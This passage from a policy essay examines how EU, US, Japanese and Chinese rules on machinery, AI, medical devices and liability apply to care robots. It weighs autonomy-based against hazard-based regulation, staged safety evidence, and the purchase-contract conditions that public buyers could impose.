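The Omnibus also removed most of the AI Act's direct duties for machinery. Instead, the European Commission must add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. They must cover risk management, human oversight, logs, monitoring after sale and reports of serious incidents. This spares makers two overlapping sets of rules. But the instructions to the Commission omit Article 26 of the AI Act, which requires organisations that use high-risk AI to assign its oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. A care home with a non-medical robot may therefore escape that duty, even though its choice of supervisor affects safety as much as the robot's design does.

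Medical devices stay directly under the AI Act, with a generous transition. A maker that has lawfully sold one unit of a model before the duties begin can keep selling that model without meeting them, as long as the design does not change significantly. This avoids forcing older robots off the market, but it also rewards makers who launch early and put off major improvements. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed significantly.

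A companion robot that infers loneliness from a resident's face probably performs emotion recognition. The Act's preamble excludes physical states such as pain and tiredness from this category, so a feeding robot that looks for signs of discomfort is close to the boundary. Paul, Weiss' law firm briefing *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports that the Commission has issued draft guidelines on which systems are high-risk. These may give makers a clearer answer.

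### Medical devices and consumer goods

The EU's Medical Device Regulation covers a care robot if the maker states a medical purpose for it, such as treating disease or compensating for a disability. The regulation sorts devices by risk into classes I, IIa, IIb and III. Makers can generally certify a simple Class I device themselves, while the higher classes need an outside assessment.

In the United States, the FDA also starts from a device's intended use. Class I devices carry the least risk and often need no review before sale. Class II devices carry moderate risk, and most, like most surgical robots, take the 510(k) route. Class III devices carry the most risk and normally need premarket approval, the FDA's most demanding route.

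A home robot with no medical purpose is an ordinary consumer product in the United States, and no federal agency has to approve it before sale. If the maker learns of a defect that could create a substantial hazard, it must report the defect within 24 hours, but by then the robot is already in people's homes. Two robots with the same arm and software can therefore face very different checks if one is marketed for housework and the other for help with a disability.

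The gap lets families buy useful machines early and keeps small companies in business. A robot that folds laundry doesn't need a clinical trial. But buyers will not use these robots only as advertised. Someone who buys a humanoid for housework and then has a stroke will probably start asking it for help that its maker never tested.

### One robot under two sets of rules

Suppose a company sells a wheeled robot with one arm. It drives itself around the home, responds to spoken requests and brings small objects. The company calls it a fetching aid for busy households.

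In the EU, the Machinery Regulation will apply unless the robot counts as a household appliance. The company would assess the risks of collisions and trapped fingers, and could follow ISO 13482 to reduce these risks. In the United States, the robot is a consumer product. If the company instead advertises it to people who cannot reach things because of paralysis, it may become a medical device in both places, probably in the lowest class, even though the robot is the same. ISO 13482 would then no longer cover it, because the standard excludes medical robots.

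Users will eventually ask the robot for tablets, even if it is only a fetching aid. The Machinery Regulation requires makers to plan for misuse that follows from "readily predictable human behaviour", so a warning in the manual against using the robot for medicine is unlikely to be enough. The company could make the robot refuse anything it recognises as a pill bottle. That would protect a confused user, but it would also stop a woman with severe arthritis from getting the painkillers she can see across the room. A better default might be for the robot to fetch a closed bottle that the user has chosen on the screen, and leave the user to check the label and open it.

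The company then adds a medicine function through a software update. How much the rules change depends on what the function does.

| What the maker says the robot does | EU medical device law | FDA |
|---|---|---|
| Fetches household objects on request | Does not apply, unless the stated purpose is medical | Does not apply, unless the stated purpose is medical |
| Reminds the user to take tablets at set times | Probably does not apply | Review before sale is unlikely |
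| Stores prescribed doses and releases them on schedule | Probably applies, with the class depending on how the software affects treatment | Resembles a "remote medication management system", a Class II device |
| Measures blood pressure and chooses the dose | Probably applies, in one of the higher classes | No close match, so a new classification or premarket approval is likely |

In the EU, if the new function puts the robot in Class IIa or above, an outside body has to assess it, and the high-risk duties will apply to its AI from August 2028. The company will also have to report serious incidents to the authorities, normally within 15 days. A medical robot still has to meet any machinery requirements that are more specific than the medical ones.

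The robot's overall autonomy has little to do with whether it becomes a medical device. The company could raise its autonomy by letting it bring a cardigan unasked, and that would not make it a medical device. If the company lowered its autonomy by requiring a button press for every dose, the robot would probably still be a medical device.

Autonomy has more effect within the medical rules. In the FDA's description of a remote medication management system, a health professional sets the schedule and the patient gives the command that releases each dose. A robot that handed over tablets without a command would fit that description less well. EU law puts some treatment devices in Class III if they also make the diagnosis that largely determines the treatment. A robot that measures, decides and doses in a closed loop comes close to meeting that condition.

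### Who is liable when someone is supposed to be watching

Suppose a night worker is assigned to supervise four care robots from a tablet while she cares for 30 residents. One robot gives a man his neighbour's medicine. A warning appeared on her screen for ten seconds while she was helping someone in the bathroom.

Under the new EU Product Liability Directive, the man can claim from the maker if the robot was defective, without proving that the maker was careless. The directive covers software, including faults in updates that the maker controls. The maker cannot reduce what it owes him by pointing out that the night worker missed the warning, though it may be able to recover some of the money from the care home. He still has to prove that the robot was defective and that the defect caused his injury, but a court can presume a defect if the maker fails to disclose relevant evidence.

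The care home may also be liable. In most legal systems an employer answers for its staff's negligence, and the home is itself at fault if it gave one person more robots than she could watch. If one of the maker's employees was steering the robot remotely, the maker answers for that employee's negligence in the same way. In the United States, liability rules vary by state, and many states let a court divide the blame among the maker, the home and the user.

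The worker is the least likely to pay, but she may lose her job. Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person in this position, who takes the blame for a system she barely controls. Surgeons face a similar problem. Lee and colleagues explain that current rules reduce risk by having the surgeon review and approve what the robot does, which leaves the surgeon responsible. They think this may be adequate for today's robots but not for more autonomous ones. It also works better for a surgeon watching one patient than for a care worker with 30 residents.

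A supervisor should carry responsibility only if she could have prevented the harm. That means she saw the problem, had time to act, had a working control, and had no more urgent duty elsewhere. The Machinery Regulation supports this view, because it requires designers to avoid "monitoring that requires lengthy concentration". A maker whose safety case depends on someone watching a screen all night has not followed that principle.

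Lower autonomy can also shift liability to the person who needs care. If a woman steers a robot into her own leg, the maker may owe her less than if the robot had been driving itself, because the EU directive allows a reduction when the injured person was at fault. A manual mode should therefore keep its force limits and sensors, so that one slip by a tired user does not leave her injured and without full compensation.

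### Rules by level or by hazard

Lee and colleagues want regulators to recognise a robot's level of autonomy. According to their history of surgical robots, the FDA put the first one it cleared, a camera holder called AESOP, in Class II in 1993, which set the precedent for the far more capable machines that followed. A rule tied to levels would require regulators to reassess a robot when it began to make decisions that a person used to make. Some have speculated that robots at the top two levels will need premarket approval.

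Lee and colleagues also point out that premarket approval takes much more time and money, which favours large companies and could leave specialties with small markets further behind. Care has many small markets. For example, a feeding arm for people who cannot lean forward may have only a few thousand potential buyers. It also needs more autonomy than the simpler Obi arm, so a rule that made autonomy expensive would affect it most.

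Autonomy levels are also too easy to dispute. Researchers already give the same bone-milling robot two different levels, and a social robot that recites a script can count as fully autonomous. Once money depends on the level, makers will look for ways to lower it, and the cheapest is to name a supervisor who does very little.

Rules based on hazard avoid this problem because a crushed hand is just as bad whether a person or the robot was in control. They also let a maker choose high autonomy for a harmless job. Their weakness is that somebody has to think of each hazard first, which is manageable for a hoist but difficult for a robot that plans its own actions, as the tests with knives, ammonia and bleach showed. Hazard assessments for machinery also tend to omit slower harms, such as a resident no longer getting visitors.

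Hazard is still the better basis for binding rules. Regulators can use the level of autonomy to raise questions, such as who would notice a mistake now that the carer has left, without basing the answers on the level itself.

### Evidence before each increase

Regulators could instead require a maker to prove that a robot is safe at one level of autonomy before it moves to the next. This bases permission on what the robot has done, but it is slow, and delay can also hurt people.

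If the medicine robot made 6,000 deliveries without an error, that would show that it goes wrong no more than once in 2,000 deliveries. A large company with 200 test robots, each making three deliveries a day, could finish this test in ten days, while a small company with ten robots working at the same rate would need 200 days.

Suppose 500 people are waiting for the small company's robot. They each need three doses a day and miss one in 20, and the robot would prevent half of those misses. Over the 200 days they need 300,000 doses, so the delay causes 7,500 missed doses.

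| True error rate of the robot | Wrong deliveries avoided by waiting, if people catch half | Missed doses caused for each wrong delivery avoided |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2,000 | 75 | 100 |
| 1 in 100 | 1,500 | 5 |

If the robot is as good as the company hopes, waiting makes sense only when a wrong delivery does at least 100 times as much harm as a missed dose, which is doubtful for most common drugs. If the robot is much worse than the company thinks, five times as much harm is enough, and waiting is probably right.

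The company can rule out the worse case quickly. About 300 error-free deliveries would show that the error rate is below 1 in 100, and ten robots can make them in ten days. A regulator could then let a few dozen households use the robot for low-risk medicines while the count continues, and withhold stronger drugs until the robots have completed all 6,000 deliveries. This would provide much of the full test's protection early, and households would miss much less care while it continues. It depends on honest record-keeping and on the early homes being similar to the later ones.

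The EU has made this kind of staged testing somewhat easier. The Omnibus allows more testing of high-risk AI in real conditions and extends a simpler form of quality management to all small and medium-sized companies. According to FPF's timeline, each EU country must also have at least one regulatory sandbox running by 2 August 2027. A sandbox is a scheme for trying out new systems under an authority's supervision. A small maker may benefit more from these measures than from weaker safety rules, since one serious accident could put it out of business.

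### How Japan and China use public money

Japan's economy and health ministries keep a joint list of care technologies they want companies to develop. The list is organised by task, such as lifting, bathing, toileting and monitoring, and a 2024 revision added help with eating and dementia. Prefectures subsidise care homes that buy such equipment.

Japan also links technology to staffing. Since 2024, some residential care homes that use monitoring devices and other technology have been able to operate with 0.9 workers for every three residents instead of one. Before reducing staff, a home must run a trial of at least three months and report that care and working conditions have not worsened. The policy's weakness is that the home running the trial also wants to save money.

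In June 2025, China's industry and civil affairs ministries announced a pilot programme for elder-care robots that runs until 2027. It pairs developers with organisations that will use the robots, and tests the robots in homes, communities and care institutions. This should expose problems that laboratory tests miss. But the ministries want to build an industry as well as protect residents, so they should publish the robots' failures along with the number in use.

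In both countries, a robot with a medical purpose must also comply with medical device rules, which classify products by risk. Public funding mostly influences which non-medical robots reach care homes, and how quickly.

### Conditions in a purchase contract

A public buyer can insist on the features it wants without waiting for new laws. For example, a city that orders 300 robots can refuse any that lack those features.

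| Condition | What the contract should require | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Regular reports on injuries, wrong deliveries, failed stops and near misses at all the maker's customers | Makers with honest records look worse than those that count less carefully |
| Disclosure of remote operation | A visible signal, a record of every connection, and the share of tasks that needed an operator | The figures reveal how unreliable the robot is |
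| Working manual mode | A way to finish or safely abandon each essential task without the robot's autonomy | Extra controls cost money, and some users cannot operate them |
| Access to logs | Copies for the care home and the resident's representative | The logs also record staff and visitors |

Incident reporting is the most urgent contract condition for non-medical robots, because the EU's new AI requirements for machinery may not apply until August 2028. It is also the condition that helps small buyers most. A care home with two robots will hardly ever see a rare fault, but it can act on one that a hospital elsewhere has reported. To avoid punishing honest makers, the contract should define what counts as a near miss and treat a missing report as a breach.

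The AI Act requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with a machine, but not when a remote operator is secretly helping it. Data protection law does require companies to explain who receives personal data, but people can easily miss a line in a privacy policy. A buyer who is paying to save labour needs to know the share of tasks done with remote help more than almost any other figure, though makers may object that it is commercially sensitive.

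The manual mode needs the most careful wording. Jonathan Ko could rescue meals because he could steer the arm himself. Someone who can press only one switch could not use a joystick, and a rule requiring one could keep a useful robot off the market. The contract should therefore specify the outcome, which is that if the software fails, a resident in a hoist comes down safely and a person who cannot feed herself still gets her lunch. This means the hoist needs a hand-operated release, and the home may need to keep enough staff on duty for a carer to feed her.

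Purchase conditions do not protect a family that buys one robot on the maker's standard terms. If every city writes its own list, a company with six employees could also spend more time on paperwork than on the robot. Public buyers could reduce that burden by agreeing on and publishing one short set of conditions, which families could then ask for too. Public buyers could also pay for the first few hundred supervised deliveries, since a small maker often cannot afford them and the public gets the evidence they produce.
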